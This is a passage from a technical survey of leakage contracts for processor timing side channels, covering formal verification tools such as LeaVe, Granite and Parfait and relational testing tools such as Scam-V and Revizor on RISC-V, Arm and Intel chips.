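$$L(R(\sigma, \mu)) = L(R(\sigma', \mu)) \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{Atk}^*(\sigma, \mu) = \text{Atk}^*(\sigma', \mu)$$

The decoupling theorem states that for a correct processor this condition is equivalent to contract satisfaction. The equivalence holds because a correct processor's R(σ, μ) is exactly the list of states from which we compute L\*(σ), so the left-hand sides of the two conditions are the same.

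The new, decoupled condition involves only two runs, both on the same machine. This cut the proof time for Sodor, an educational processor with two pipeline stages, from 33.5 hours to 98 minutes.

Someone still has to prove functional correctness separately, because a functional bug can hide a leak. Wang and colleagues consider an instruction that should set a register to zero but, because of a bug, leaves the old value there. Suppose the old value is secret and the next instruction is a multiplication whose duration depends on the register. According to the ISA, the register holds zero in two runs with different secrets, so the contract traces agree while the timing differs, and the processor violates its contract. If we instead read the register from the faulty processor, the contract observations differ, so the decoupled condition does not require the two runs to take the same time.

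### What LeaVe proved

Wang and colleagues built LeaVe, a tool that checks the decoupled condition for processors written in Verilog. It places two copies of the processor side by side, much like the product programs used for software. It assumes the contract observations agree whenever both copies retire an instruction. If only one copy is ready, it waits for the other.

The tool then looks for invariants that relate the two copies in every cycle. It starts by guessing that each register and wire has the same value in both copies. A solver searches for counterexamples, and the tool removes the guesses they refute, repeating until the remaining guesses all hold jointly. For Sodor, 1,732 guesses remained. If one of the remaining guesses is that both copies always retire in the same cycle, the attacker cannot tell the two runs apart.

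A timing difference can appear before the contract observation that justifies it. A slow division holds up the processor while it runs, but its divisor enters the contract trace only when the division retires. LeaVe therefore assumes that the observations will also agree for a fixed number of cycles into the future. For Ibex, a production-quality core on which a division can take 37 cycles, this number was 38. If the number is too small, the proof may fail, but the tool never wrongly accepts a processor as a result.

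Wang and colleagues evaluated LeaVe on three open-source 32-bit RISC-V designs and several variants, using a virtual machine with eight processor cores. They tried many combinations of observations for each design, and the table gives the least revealing contract that LeaVe could prove. All of these contracts reveal the program counter and the current instruction, since the two runs may start with different programs in memory. The third column lists what else they reveal.

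| Processor | Pipeline stages | Further observations in the contract | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRISCV | 2 | none | 7 minutes |
| DarkRISCV | 3 | none | 11 minutes |
| Sodor | 2 | branch outcomes | 98 minutes |
| Ibex, default | 2 | branch outcomes, whether a divisor is 0, whether memory accesses are aligned | 24.7 hours |
| Ibex with a small cache | 2 | branch outcomes, whether a divisor is 0, memory addresses | 23.3 hours |
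| Ibex with a variable-time multiplier | 2 | branch outcomes, whether a divisor is 0, whether memory accesses are aligned, multiplication operands | 21.5 hours |

The Sodor result needs explaining, because the program counter usually shows which way a branch went. LeaVe found the exception, a branch whose target is the next instruction. The program continues at the same place whether or not it takes the branch, but the processor always predicts that it will not. A taken branch therefore needs extra cycles, so the contract has to reveal the outcome.

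The table shows which of the three fragments from the first section leak on the default version of Ibex. The branch fragment leaks, as it does almost everywhere. The lookup r := T[s] does not leak if the table T consists of aligned four-byte entries, because this version has no cache. The division r := x / s does not leak either, because only division by 0 is fast and s is positive. A programmer who knows the processor's contract can therefore safely write code that the usual constant-time rules forbid. But this code would not be safe even on the version in the next row, which has a small cache. A read there takes three cycles if the data is in the cache and four if it is not, so the lookup leaks.

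The theorems assume that programs contain only legal, unprivileged, uncompressed instructions and that no interrupts or exceptions occur. They also assume that the attacker watches the processor but never sends it input. Wang and colleagues had to supply a few candidate invariants by hand.

### Finding a contract automatically

LeaVe checks a proposed contract. *Synthesizing Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts for RISC-V Open-Source Processors* (Mohr, Guarnieri and Reineke, 2024) shows how to generate one automatically. It defines 762 atoms for the RISC-V instruction set, covering operands, addresses, memory contents, alignment, branches and dependencies between nearby instructions. A contract is any subset of these atoms.

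To choose among the subsets, they generated pairs of short programs that differ in one respect, such as the value of a single operand. They simulated each pair on the processor and recorded whether the retirement times differed and which atoms would have distinguished the two programs. They then used an optimizer to search for the contract that covers every observed timing difference while distinguishing as few other pairs as possible.

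The divider shows how this works. Suppose that there are three test pairs:

| Test pair | Does the timing differ? | Atoms that distinguish the pair |
|---|---|---|
| divisors 0 and 42 | yes | divisor, fast path |
| divisors 7 and 42 | no | divisor |
| dividends 5 and 9, same divisor | no | dividend |

To distinguish the first pair, the optimizer must include either the divisor atom or the fast-path atom. The divisor atom would also distinguish the second pair, which the attacker cannot tell apart, so the optimizer chooses the fast-path atom. Mohr and colleagues measure a contract's quality by its precision, the share of the pairs it distinguishes that the attacker can also distinguish. Here the precision is 50 percent for {divisor} and 100 percent for {fast path}.

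If the first pair were missing from the tests, the optimizer would choose the empty contract, and the processor would violate it. A contract synthesized from tests is therefore only as reliable as the tests. Mohr and colleagues accepted this limitation because verification did not scale to one of their two targets, the CVA6 core, which is complex enough to run Linux. They found previously undocumented leaks with this method.

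*Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025) describes LeaSyn, a tool that combines this kind of synthesis with LeaVe's proofs. It produced contracts for six processors from three families, all in under 48 hours, and proved that each processor satisfies its contract. The contracts were significantly more precise than earlier ones for these processors. But LeaSyn can choose only among the atoms it is given, and according to Reineke, people still have to guess which atoms will describe a processor's leakage well.

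### Contracts for speculative processors

The contracts that LeaVe checks follow the program as the ISA defines it and leave out instructions that run only on a wrong guess. A processor vulnerable to Spectre cannot satisfy a constant-time contract of this form. In the bounds-check example, the contract trace ends after the failed comparison, but the timing depends on secret data beyond the end of the array.

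One remedy is to include the wrong guesses in the contract. Under an "always-mispredict" contract, the idealized machine first takes the wrong side of every branch for a fixed number of steps, adds what it does there to the trace, and then goes back and takes the right side. A real processor guesses wrong only some of the time, so intuitively the contract reveals at least as much as the processor does. Proving this is laborious. The proof in the paper that introduced these contracts takes up 25 dense pages for a simple processor with speculation and out-of-order execution.

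Much of the difficulty comes from keeping four runs aligned. An instruction may take many cycles, and several instructions may overlap in one cycle, so a step of the contract does not correspond to a fixed number of hardware steps. The runs may also go on forever, which rules out a simple induction on their length. Correnson and colleagues developed a system of proof rules for this in the proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq. The rules let the researcher build the relation between all the states during the proof, whereas older techniques require guessing the complete relation beforehand. Correnson and colleagues proved that the rules never lead to a false conclusion and suffice to prove every true statement of this form.

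They applied the system to an always-mispredict contract for a processor that speculates on branches, and to an ordinary contract for one that executes instructions out of order. Both processors are simple mathematical models, not manufacturable designs, but a small, well-understood program checks every step of the proof. A LeaVe result, by contrast, depends on the correctness of LeaVe and the solver it uses.

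### Granite

*Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) uses Rocq to verify a processor design that standard tools can turn into a working circuit. The core has four pipeline stages, runs a representative subset of RISC-V, and supports branch prediction, exceptions, interrupts and communication with external devices. The attacker sees the timing signals on the wires to those devices in every cycle and can also send signals into the core. A single theorem covers both correctness and security, so the proof doesn't have to assume that the processor implements the ISA correctly.

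Lau and colleagues express security as the existence of a function, as Conoly and colleagues did for programs. (Erbsen and Chlipala worked on both projects.) For some function f and all public and secret inputs,

$$\text{Atk}^*(\text{pub}, \text{sec}) = f(\text{pub},\ L^*(\text{pub}, \text{sec}))$$

The proof constructs f by running a second copy of the processor, called the shadow core, without giving it any secrets. Its data memory starts with dummy values such as zeros. Wherever real data could affect the timing, the shadow core uses the contract trace instead, which records whether each branch is taken and the address of each memory access. The processor's multiplier may be faster when an operand is zero, so the trace also includes one bit for each multiplication, which is set if an operand is zero. The shadow core multiplies zeros if the bit is set and nonzero numbers if it isn't.

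The proof shows that the shadow core and the real core always have the same timing. If a secret could affect the real core's timing in a way the contract does not list, for instance through a speculative read, the two cores' timing would at some point differ, and the proof would be impossible. Lau and colleagues therefore did not need a list of known attacks.

Interrupts require an additional condition because the ISA gives a processor some freedom to choose which instruction to finish before it handles an interrupt. A processor could handle an interrupt immediately if a secret bit is 1 and slightly later if it is 0, and still be correct by the usual standard. Granite requires this choice to depend only on public information and what the contract has already revealed. Conoly and colleagues placed a similar restriction on a compiler's choice of memory addresses.

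The proof also exposed a mistake in the contract. Lau and colleagues had begun with the usual constant-time rules. But RISC-V programs can also write to a register called mtvec, which holds the address where the processor continues after an interrupt. If a program stores a secret there, the next interrupt makes the processor jump to a secret-dependent address. Lau and colleagues could not complete the proof until the contract covered writes to mtvec and to a second register that controls interrupts. The earlier work by Conoly and colleagues had missed this leak because a proof about software alone assumes that the contract covers every leak and doesn't check it against the processor.

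Finally, Lau and colleagues wrote a checker that marks each value in a RISC-V program as public or secret and rejects the program if a secret reaches a branch condition, an address or a slow instruction. They proved that any program the checker accepts is constant-time under the contract. The checker accepted a compiled version of Salsa20, an encryption algorithm, in less than a second. The proofs about the checker and the processor combine into one theorem that when this program runs on this processor, the timing on the external wires does not depend on the secrets.

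The combined theorem refers only to the program, the circuit, its surroundings and the wires that the attacker sees, not to the contract. Its users therefore don't have to check the contract, about 700 lines of code, as they would if they had only the processor proof. If the contract revealed too little, the proof about the processor would fail, and if it revealed too much, the proof about the program would fail. Errors in the description of the RISC-V instructions cannot undermine the result either. Nor can compiler errors, because the checker examines the compiled program.

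Readers still have to trust some things, including Rocq itself, the definition of what the attacker sees, and a 200-line program that translates the verified circuit into the hardware description language. The largest is the memory system. Lau and colleagues did not verify caches, and assume that the time a memory access takes may depend on addresses but not on stored values. A data-memory-dependent prefetcher like the one in Apple's processors would break this assumption.

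The theorem excludes power consumption, electromagnetic radiation, timing differences within a clock cycle and attackers with physical access. It covers a processor that runs one thread, so it does not address attacks like CacheBleed and PortSmash, in which the attacker's program shares the core. The Salsa20 proof also does not cover code that handles interrupts, because the checker cannot analyse such code.

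### Promises from Arm, Intel and RISC-V

None of these proofs concerns a processor from Intel, AMD or Arm. Arm and Intel do promise, however, that the timing of certain listed instructions does not depend on the data they work with. Arm calls this feature data-independent timing (DIT), and Intel calls it data operand independent timing (DOIT). The RISC-V extensions Zkt and Zvkt require the same for their own lists of instructions. Software on Arm and Intel processors has to turn the guarantee on by setting a mode bit, while a RISC-V processor with these extensions always provides it.

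Programmers previously had to guess this kind of information, as Kyber's developers did with division in the reference code. We could try to read the list as a contract with atoms for control flow and memory addresses, plus one for each operand of every instruction that is not on the list. The data operands of the listed instructions would not appear in the trace.

Reineke gives two reasons why this is harder than it looks. The first is that the promise covers only data operands. He quotes *Let's DOIT*, a 2025 study by Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, which notes that timing may still depend on factors "such as addresses, immediate values, and instruction encoding". The contract would have to include these factors too, which is acceptable for most cryptographic code because its instructions are public and its addresses should be as well.

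Speculation is the more serious problem. The vendors' promises do not rule out timing differences from instructions the processor runs on a wrong guess. A processor could satisfy the promises for every listed instruction and still leak a secret through the speculative read in the bounds-check example. The contract would therefore need a description of speculation that the promises do not provide, like the one in the always-mispredict contract. *Let's DOIT* examines how to compile cryptographic code for Intel's guarantee while accounting for speculation. Reineke still considers it an open research question how to express any of these guarantees precisely as a contract.

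Even with a precise contract, users would have to trust the vendor's claim that the processor satisfies it. Commercial designs are secret, so outside researchers can only test finished chips, for example with a tool called Revizor.

### How far the proofs scale

Vendors have access to their own designs, but Reineke thinks these are probably too complex for current verification methods. LeaVe took about a day to verify a core with two pipeline stages, and its theory covers only processors that retire at most one instruction per cycle, while those in laptops and servers retire several. Other researchers have used a method called Contract Shadow Logic to verify a simple out-of-order processor.

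VeloCT, a related tool, can handle BOOM, a much more complex out-of-order core, but proves a more limited result. It finds a set of instructions that programs can safely use on secret data. The proof does not cover programs that use any branches or memory accesses, even ones that depend only on public data, and almost every program needs both.

Granite approaches scaling differently, by dividing the processor into parts. Each part has its own specification of what its timing may depend on, and the proof about the whole uses only these specifications. A designer can replace the multiplier with another that meets the same specification without repeating the main proof. Adding a branch predictor took Lau and colleagues less than a day and did not change the contract. Adding interrupts required changes to both the contract and the proof. These results are encouraging, but the largest processor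 verified this way has four pipeline stages and executes instructions in order.

Reineke suggests that designing processors to satisfy a contract by construction may be easier than verifying finished designs. Hardware designers do not yet have a method for designing processors this way.

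## Testing a leakage model on hardware that cannot be inspected

Outside researchers without access to a commercial chip's design cannot prove that it satisfies a leakage contract, but they can run programs on the chip and look for a case where it leaks more than the contract allows. A single such case shows that the chip violates the contract, while tests that find none are much weaker evidence that it complies.

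### Relational testing

Contract satisfaction requires any two runs with the same contract trace to look the same to the attacker. Relational testing searches for two runs that break this rule. The bounds check from the section on speculation serves as an example. If the input is less than the size of A, the program loads y := A[input] and then z := B[y].

Suppose the contract is the ordinary address-trace model, which leaves out speculation. A has 16 entries. B has one-byte entries and starts at the beginning of a 64-byte cache line.

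1. The tester generates a program. Here it happens to be the bounds check.
2. The tester finds two inputs with the same contract trace. In both, the program receives the input 20, but the memory at position 20 of A holds 0 in one case and 100 in the other. According to the ISA, the program makes one comparison and stops, so the traces agree.
3. The tester runs the program on the chip with each input, starting both times from the same microarchitectural state as far as possible.
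4. After each run, the tester measures what an attacker could measure, such as which cache lines the program has used. If the chip mispredicts the branch, the first run loads the first line of B and the second run loads the second line.
5. The measurements differ although the contract traces agree, so the chip violates the contract.

*Revizor* (Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues, 2021) explains why this works without access to the chip's design. The tester compares contract traces only with each other and measurements only with each other, so nobody has to model how the hardware turns a contract trace into a measurement. An ISA emulator is enough to compute the contract traces.

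The second and third steps are the hard ones because two random inputs rarely have the same contract trace, and a commercial chip has no command for setting its branch predictor to a chosen state.

### Scam-V and the Cortex-A53

Nemati, Buiras and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of Abstract Side-Channel Models for Computer Architectures*, used a solver for the second step. Their tool, Scam-V, first executes the program with symbols in place of numbers. For each path this gives a condition p under which the program takes it, and a list l of observations written as formulas. For any two paths, the solver then looks for starting states σ and σ′ with

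$$p_1(\sigma)\ \wedge\ p_2(\sigma')\ \wedge\ l_1(\sigma) = l_2(\sigma')$$

In one of their examples, the program reads memory at address x₁ if a flag is set and at x₂ × x₃ otherwise. Under the model, an observer sees the cache line of each access but not the control flow. To pair the two paths, the solver must find values that put x₁ in one run and x₂ × x₃ in the other in the same cache line. One solution is x₁ = 130 for the first run and x₂ = 2, x₃ = 64 for the second, because addresses 130 and 128 are in the same 64-byte block.

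Nemati and colleagues tested the Cortex-A53, a small Arm core, on a Raspberry Pi 3. Its first-level data cache has 128 sets, each with room for four lines, and the address determines which set a line goes into. They cleared the cache before each run and read its final contents with privileged debug instructions, so the attacker in their tests sees more than a real one would. They ran each test ten times and set it aside as inconclusive if the results varied.

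| What the model reveals | Programs | Tests | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache set of each access | random | 20,872 | 18 |
| Cache set of each access | sequences of reads | 39,660 | 19 |
| Accesses to sets 61–127 only | reads at regular intervals | 36,160 | 3,460 |
| Accesses to sets 64–127 only | reads at regular intervals | 37,843 | 0 |
| Cache line of each access | random | 20,256 | 0 |
| Cache line of each access | sequences of reads | 23,120 | 5 |
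| Cache line of each access | aimed at early eviction | 23,290 | 16 |

The first model was known to be wrong for this cache and served as a check on the method. The second assumes that cache colouring, a defence that reserves some cache sets for the victim, prevents the attacker from learning anything about those sets. The prefetcher breaks this assumption. When it detects reads at regular intervals, it goes on loading lines at the same interval. If the victim's reads end close to the boundary between the victim's part of the cache and the attacker's, the prefetched lines land in the attacker's part. The violations disappeared when the boundary was at set 64, where each part fits exactly into a 4,096-byte page. Nemati and colleagues conjecture that the prefetcher stops at page boundaries.

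The researchers had expected the cache-line model to hold, but the core sometimes evicts a line while its set still has free space. They named this undocumented behaviour previction. Previction depends on the time between reads, so the final cache contents reveal something about timing.

Another violation affects software more directly. A program makes five reads, and the two inputs differ only in the address of the third, by 32 bytes within one cache line. After one run the line from the first read is still in the cache, and after the other it is gone. This pair also refutes the stricter version of the model that reveals control flow, the observer that scatter-gather was designed for. A proof against the cache-line observer therefore does not carry over to this core. Nemati and colleagues were not looking for practical attacks, so the result does not show that anyone can steal a key this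 way.

### Observation refinement

A solver that can return any valid pair tends to return many that are nearly the same. It may, for instance, go through all the values of a register that has no effect on the cache. Buiras, Nemati and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of Side-Channel Models via Observation Refinement*, added a way to direct the search. The tester picks an extra observation X that the model leaves out and that the chip might leak. As Reineke explains it, the solver then has to find pairs that agree under the contract A but differ once X is added:

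$$L_A^*(\sigma) = L_A^*(\sigma') \ \text{ and }\ L_{A+X}^*(\sigma) \neq L_{A+X}^*(\sigma')$$

For the bounds check, X could be the addresses the program would read after a wrong guess. The solver then skips every pair with the same value at position 20, because both runs would load the same cache lines even on a chip that speculates.

With this method Buiras and colleagues found a speculative leak in the Cortex-A53, which they called SiSCLoak and described as surprising. In 2020 Nemati and colleagues had written that the core does not support speculative execution and is therefore resilient to Spectre. *Speculative Leakage in ARM Cortex-A53* (2020) corrects this. The core can execute a read on a mispredicted path but cannot use the result in a later instruction. The bounds check is safe on this core because its second read needs the value from the first. A program that already has the secret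 in a register when it reaches the branch can leak it with one read.

### Revizor on Intel processors

Oleksenko and colleagues built Revizor for much more complex chips. It generates short random programs whose jumps only go forward, and gives each program many random inputs. It uses only four registers, one or two pages of memory and inputs with little randomness, to make equal contract traces likely. A modified emulator computes the contract traces. When the contract allows branch misprediction, for example, the emulator acts like the always-mispredict machine from the previous section and follows each wrong guess for up to 250 instructions.

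Revizor takes its measurements with a Prime+Probe attack on the first-level data cache under ideal conditions, with hyperthreading, prefetching and interrupts switched off. Because the tester cannot set the branch predictor's state, Revizor runs all the inputs in sequence, so each run trains the predictor for the next. Two inputs may then give different measurements just because of their positions in the sequence. Revizor therefore swaps them and reports a violation only if the difference remains.

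They tested two Intel processors, a Skylake Core i7-6700 and a Coffee Lake Core i7-9700, against four contracts. All four reveal control flow and memory addresses but not the operands of divisions. They differ in the speculation they allow:

| Chip and instructions tested | No speculation | Reads that skip earlier writes | Wrong branches | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skylake, arithmetic | – | – | – | – |
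| Skylake, with memory access | Spectre-v4 | – | Spectre-v4 | – |
| Skylake, with memory access and division | Spectre-v4 | new v4 variant | Spectre-v4 | new v4 variant |
| The same, with Intel's v4 patch | – | – | – | – |
| Skylake, patched, with memory access and branches | Spectre-v1 | Spectre-v1 | – | – |
| The same, with division | Spectre-v1 | Spectre-v1 | new v1 variant | new v1 variant |
| Skylake, patched, with memory access and assists | MDS | MDS | MDS | MDS |
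| Coffee Lake, patched, with memory access and assists | LVI-Null | LVI-Null | LVI-Null | LVI-Null |

A dash means that 24 hours of testing found no violation, or that a contract allowing less leakage had already passed. An assist is a detour through the processor's internal code, for instance to update a page table. In MDS, a read that needs an assist can briefly return old data from internal buffers. Coffee Lake has a hardware fix for MDS, but it still has a known flaw called LVI-Null.

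The two new variants come from a race between a division and the processor's detection of a mispredicted branch. Suppose a program divides two numbers and then, on the mispredicted path, uses the quotient as an address. If the division finishes before the processor detects the misprediction, the read leaves a trace in the cache; otherwise, the read never happens. The cache therefore reveals how long the division took. Oleksenko and colleagues did not report the variants to Intel because existing defences prevent them.

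Revizor ran just over 200 programs an hour, with several hundred inputs each. On average, it took 4 minutes 51 seconds to find the first violation of the contract without speculation for Spectre-v1, under eight minutes for MDS and LVI-Null, and 73 minutes for Spectre-v4. Testing a small part of the large search space was enough because these leaks appear in a great many programs and a tester needs to find only one such program.

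The same method can check an assumption behind a defence. Some proposed Spectre defences assume that a write does not change the cache until the processor is sure the write should happen. Revizor found no violation of this assumption on Skylake but did find one on Coffee Lake.

Later versions discard programs that cause no visible speculation, and construct the inputs so that their contract traces are equal from the start. According to Reineke, this led to the discovery of several previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors. A 2025 version by Oleksenko and others tests the boundaries between security domains. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (Geier, Hajipour and Reineke, 2025) describes how it generates programs that cross from one virtual machine to another, or from the operating system's kernel to a user's program.

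### Testing before manufacture

Geier and colleagues apply relational testing to processors whose design they can read. They simulate two copies of the core in lockstep, running the same program on different data. The simulation has no measurement noise, and it shows differences inside the core even if an attacker cannot yet see them.

The tool uses these internal differences to guide the search. In each clock cycle, the simulator records which registers differ between the two copies. If a program produces a new pattern of differences, the tool keeps the program and modifies it to make others. The most elaborate version is more likely to pick programs with rare patterns to modify.

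The two cores tested, Rocket and BOOM, are open-source RISC-V designs. Rocket executes instructions in order, and BOOM is the complex out-of-order core for which VeloCT could prove only a limited result. The attacker sees only the total running time. Geier and colleagues left out multiplication and division because multiplication timing produced violations almost immediately.

On Rocket, guidance doubled the median number of patterns reached in 10,000 tests, from 26,587 to 54,325. Tests there found no violation of the constant-time contracts, even in runs of up to a million tests. On BOOM the increase was about nine percent. The contract used for BOOM also reveals every value the program loads from memory, and the core was known to violate it. Over 100 runs, the median number of tests before the first violation was 279 with guidance and 338.5 without.

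Geier and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that greater coverage leads to faster discovery, because the difference between 279 and 338.5 is not statistically significant (p = 0.187). The guided search was significantly faster only than an unguided version that kept 100 earlier programs to build on instead of 1,000. The leaks may also have been too easy to find for guidance to help much, since it starts only after the tool has collected 100 programs, and many runs find a leak before then or soon after.

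Being able to read the design has more certain benefits. A designer can still fix a leak before manufacture, and can start both copies from the same state. Matching the states took some care, because resetting the simulated core at first marked the caches as empty without erasing them, and the leftover data produced "leaks" that nobody could reproduce.

### What a run without violations supports

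When relational testing finds nothing, it shows only that the generated programs, run with the chosen inputs and starting states, caused no repeatable difference in the measurement used.

The choice of generator matters a great deal, as the Cortex-A53 results show. Random programs gave no violation of the cache-line model in 20,256 tests. If each test has an independent probability p of exposing a violation, the chance of n tests without one is

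$$(1 - p)^n$$

If each test exposes a violation with probability p, the chance that 20,256 tests find none is below five percent once p is greater than about 0.015 percent, or one in 6,750. The result is therefore good evidence that random programs rarely expose a violation, but an attacker will not pick programs at random. Programs made only of reads exposed a violation in about one of 4,600 tests, and programs aimed at early eviction exposed one in about one of 1,460.

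Revizor's results depend on similar choices. Its programs contain no loops, and it leaves out some instructions, including shifts, because the emulator sometimes gets them wrong. It looks only at the final state of one cache, not at the order of accesses. It ran with hyperthreading and prefetching switched off, so it could not have found PortSmash or a leaky prefetcher. Oleksenko and colleagues argue that one cache is enough to detect every known speculative vulnerability, because each can be observed through several channels, but they do not claim this for unknown ones. To suppress noise, they also ignore any measurement that occurs only once in 50 repetitions, which could hide a rare leak.

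One clean result in their own paper was misleading. They tested the unpatched Skylake for 24 hours against a contract that allowed reads to skip earlier writes, and found no violation. An anonymous reviewer then repeated the experiment and found one, a new variant of Spectre-v4 that Intel's existing patch also prevents.

A violation can also be a false alarm, because the test relies on more than the contract. Some of Scam-V's failures came from a mistake in a widely used formal model of the Arm instruction set, which treated "branch if not zero" as "branch if zero". Others came from the tool's own translation, which missed reads whose results the program discards. Someone therefore has to examine each violation before attributing it to the chip.

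### Revising a refuted model

After confirming a violation, testers usually add a clause to the contract that makes the two contract traces differ. The bounds check is a counterexample to the contract without speculation but not to the always-mispredict contract, whose trace contains the address of B[0] in one run and B[100] in the other. Any violation of the revised contract must then have a different cause. Oleksenko and colleagues found the variants with division this way, after allowing the better-known leaks that their tests would otherwise have found first.

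The reviewer's counterexample shows how much can depend on the wording of a clause. The program writes to a memory location, reads it twice through two different pointers, and uses the difference between the two values as an address. In the emulator, either both reads skip the write or neither does, so the difference is always zero. The chip presumably let only one read skip the write. Arranz-Olmos and colleagues define speculative constant-time with a separate prediction for each read, so their definition would allow for this case.

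In 2023, Jana Hofmann and colleagues studied what processors do speculatively after an exception, such as an access to a forbidden page. As Reineke describes it, their method was to start with a simple leakage model and refine it each time testing found a leak it had not predicted. This gave them a systematic record of how the processors behave after exceptions, and they also discovered three vulnerabilities.

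Mohr and colleagues use the optimizer described in the previous section to automate part of this for open designs. Their tool also ranks the atoms by how many harmless pairs they rule out, so that a person can replace the worst ones with more precise ones.

If the contract is revised, programmers have to redo every existing proof before it applies to that chip again, and some programs will no longer pass. The alternative is to keep the contract and change the chip's behaviour, as Intel's patch for Spectre-v4 does. With the patch on, Revizor found no violation of even the strictest contract in 24 hours of testing programs with arithmetic, memory access and division.

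## Verification down to the clock cycle, and leakage below it

A revised contract may also be incomplete. *Leakage models are a leaky abstraction* (Athalye, Kaashoek and colleagues, 2023) proposed abandoning leakage models in proofs about timing. They instead prove directly, from the program and the complete processor design, that the number of clock cycles does not depend on the secret.

They complain that verified libraries make assumptions about hardware that are unchecked or false. HACL\*, for example, forbids division of secrets but allows multiplication, which takes variable time on some ARM and i386 processors.

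### Running a circuit on symbols

An ordinary hardware simulator calculates every bit of a processor's state in every cycle. It can show how long a program takes with one key, but there are too many keys to try them all. A symbolic simulator replaces each unknown bit with a variable and calculates with formulas.

Reineke's divider, which is slow unless the divisor is 0 or 1, shows what happens. We put the symbol s in the divisor register. After one cycle, the signal that ends the division is neither 0 nor 1 but the formula

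$$\text{done} = (s = 0) \lor (s = 1)$$

The start time of the next instruction and the running time now both depend on s. In a divider that always takes 32 cycles, the signal is the constant 0 until the last cycle, when it becomes the constant 1. The quotient is still a complicated formula in s, but this is harmless because it does not affect timing.

If T(k) is the number of cycles until the program finishes with the key k, the simulator has to establish that

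$$\exists N\ \ \forall k:\quad T(k) = N$$

This is noninterference for an observer who sees only the total number of cycles. The proof needs no list of leaky instructions.

Athalye and colleagues built a tool called Chroniton for this, in about 100 lines of code on top of existing software that translates Verilog for symbolic execution. Their test program starts up the processor and signs a 100-byte message with an off-the-shelf implementation of the Ed25519 signature scheme. They made the private key symbolic and simulated millions of cycles on two open-source RISC-V processors. Chroniton took 24 hours to prove that signing always takes the same number of cycles on biRISC-V, the slower of the two to verify, which has six pipeline stages and can start two instructions per cycle. It took 10 hours to prove the same for X25519 on a simplified version of OpenTitan's accelerator for cryptographic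 arithmetic.

Each result covers one complete program that starts from a largely fixed state, such as the state after a reset. This suits the OpenTitan accelerator, which clears its state and runs each operation without interruption, but it doesn't suit a library. The developer of an Ed25519 library can prove that a small test program calling one of its functions runs in constant time, but an application may call that function when the branch predictor is in a different state.

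The developer could also make the predictor's state symbolic. But if too much of the processor is symbolic, the simulator also covers states the processor can never reach, and these may make the proof fail. If too little is symbolic, the proof leaves out some states the processor can reach. Athalye and colleagues did not know how to find the right set of states for a sophisticated processor, so they had no general result for library code. They had also not tried the method on desktop or server processors.

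### When the output depends on the secret

Later work by the same group deals with hardware security modules (HSMs), small separate computers that keep a key off the main machine. A certificate authority, for instance, may keep its signing key in an HSM, so an intruder on the main server can request signatures but cannot copy the key.

In *Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, Athalye (2024) argues that noninterference does not fit such a device. An attacker who has taken over the server sees everything on the output wires, including signatures, which have to depend on the key. He instead uses information-preserving refinement, which requires that the wires reveal nothing beyond what a short specification of the device allows.

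One of his examples is an HSM that protects a backup key with a four-digit PIN. According to its specification, it returns the key if the guess is correct and an error otherwise, and it stops accepting guesses after ten wrong ones in a row. The definition compares two situations:

- In the real world, the attacker is connected to the circuit. A small program called the driver translates an operation such as "retrieve with guess 1234" into signals on the wires, but the attacker can also ignore the driver and set the wires directly.
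- In the ideal world, there is no circuit. A program called the emulator has to produce the signals for every cycle, and it can learn about the secrets only by calling the operations in the specification.

With d for the driver and e for the emulator, the circuit satisfies the property if

$$\exists e:\quad \text{Real}(\text{circuit}, d) \equiv \text{Ideal}(\text{specification}, e)$$

where ≡ means that no sequence of inputs produces different outputs in the two worlds.

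Suppose the stored PIN is 1337 and the device checks guesses with the C function strcmp, which stops at the first character that differs. The error arrives later for the guess 1234 than for 0000, because the first digit of 1234 is correct. The emulator gets the same error from the specification in both cases, so no emulator can reproduce the correct delay for each guess, and the device fails verification.

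The idea resembles the shadow core in Granite, which reproduces the timing of the real core without its secrets. But information-preserving refinement also rules out leaks unrelated to timing. Athalye's examples include a reply whose unused bytes contain old memory contents, and a device that reports a wrong guess before saving the new count of attempts. The iPhone 5s had a bug like the second example.

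### Parfait

The group's first tool for this property, Knox, compared the specification with the circuit in a single step. It could not handle public-key cryptography, because the gap between a mathematical definition of a signature and an optimized program on a pipelined processor was too large for the solver. *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, by Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, describes Parfait, which splits the comparison into smaller steps. This works because the property is transitive. If the circuit refines an assembly program and the assembly program refines the specification, then the circuit refines the specification.

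Parfait uses five levels: the specification, a program in a language designed for proofs, a C program, an assembly program, and the complete circuit with the program in its memory. At the first four levels, a whole command such as "sign this message" is one step, so timing does not appear. At the circuit level, each step is one clock cycle, so the same command takes millions of steps, and the proof connecting assembly to circuit has to account for each one.

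Athalye and colleagues took their signature code and its correctness proof from HACL\*. They no longer have to assume that multiplication takes constant time, because their last proof covers the actual multiplier.

The four HSMs verified with Parfait include one that signs certificates and one that hashes passwords. The certificate signer on the Ibex processor consists of 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of Verilog, and its specification is 40 lines long. Once an application had been verified on Ibex, verifying it on another processor, PicoRV32, took two more hours of a developer's time, not counting the work on the application and on Parfait itself.

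Users still have to trust the specification, the driver, and a pen-and-paper argument that connects the results of three proof tools. The specifications cannot use randomness, and the method does not yet extend to processors that execute instructions out of order.

### Why others keep the contract

The main argument for contracts is that proofs can be reused. Verifying ten programs directly against ten processors requires a proof for each of the 100 combinations. With a contract, ten proofs about programs and ten about processors are enough. Contract satisfaction also covers every program and every initial state of the caches and predictors, coverage that Chroniton lacks for library code.

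A contract also lets a chip maker keep its design secret. Gourjon (2024), in *Verifiable Side-Channel Security*, points out that developers can move verified software to another processor without seeing how that processor works, whereas Chroniton and Parfait need the complete Verilog code.

Finally, programmers can read a contract before they write any code to learn which operations to keep away from secrets. A failed proof about one chip gives them less guidance. But Wang, Mohr and colleagues (2025), who develop contracts themselves, call the work of writing a good one "challenging, time-consuming, and error-prone". The 40 lines that a Parfait user has to read are simpler than a contract and do not mention hardware.

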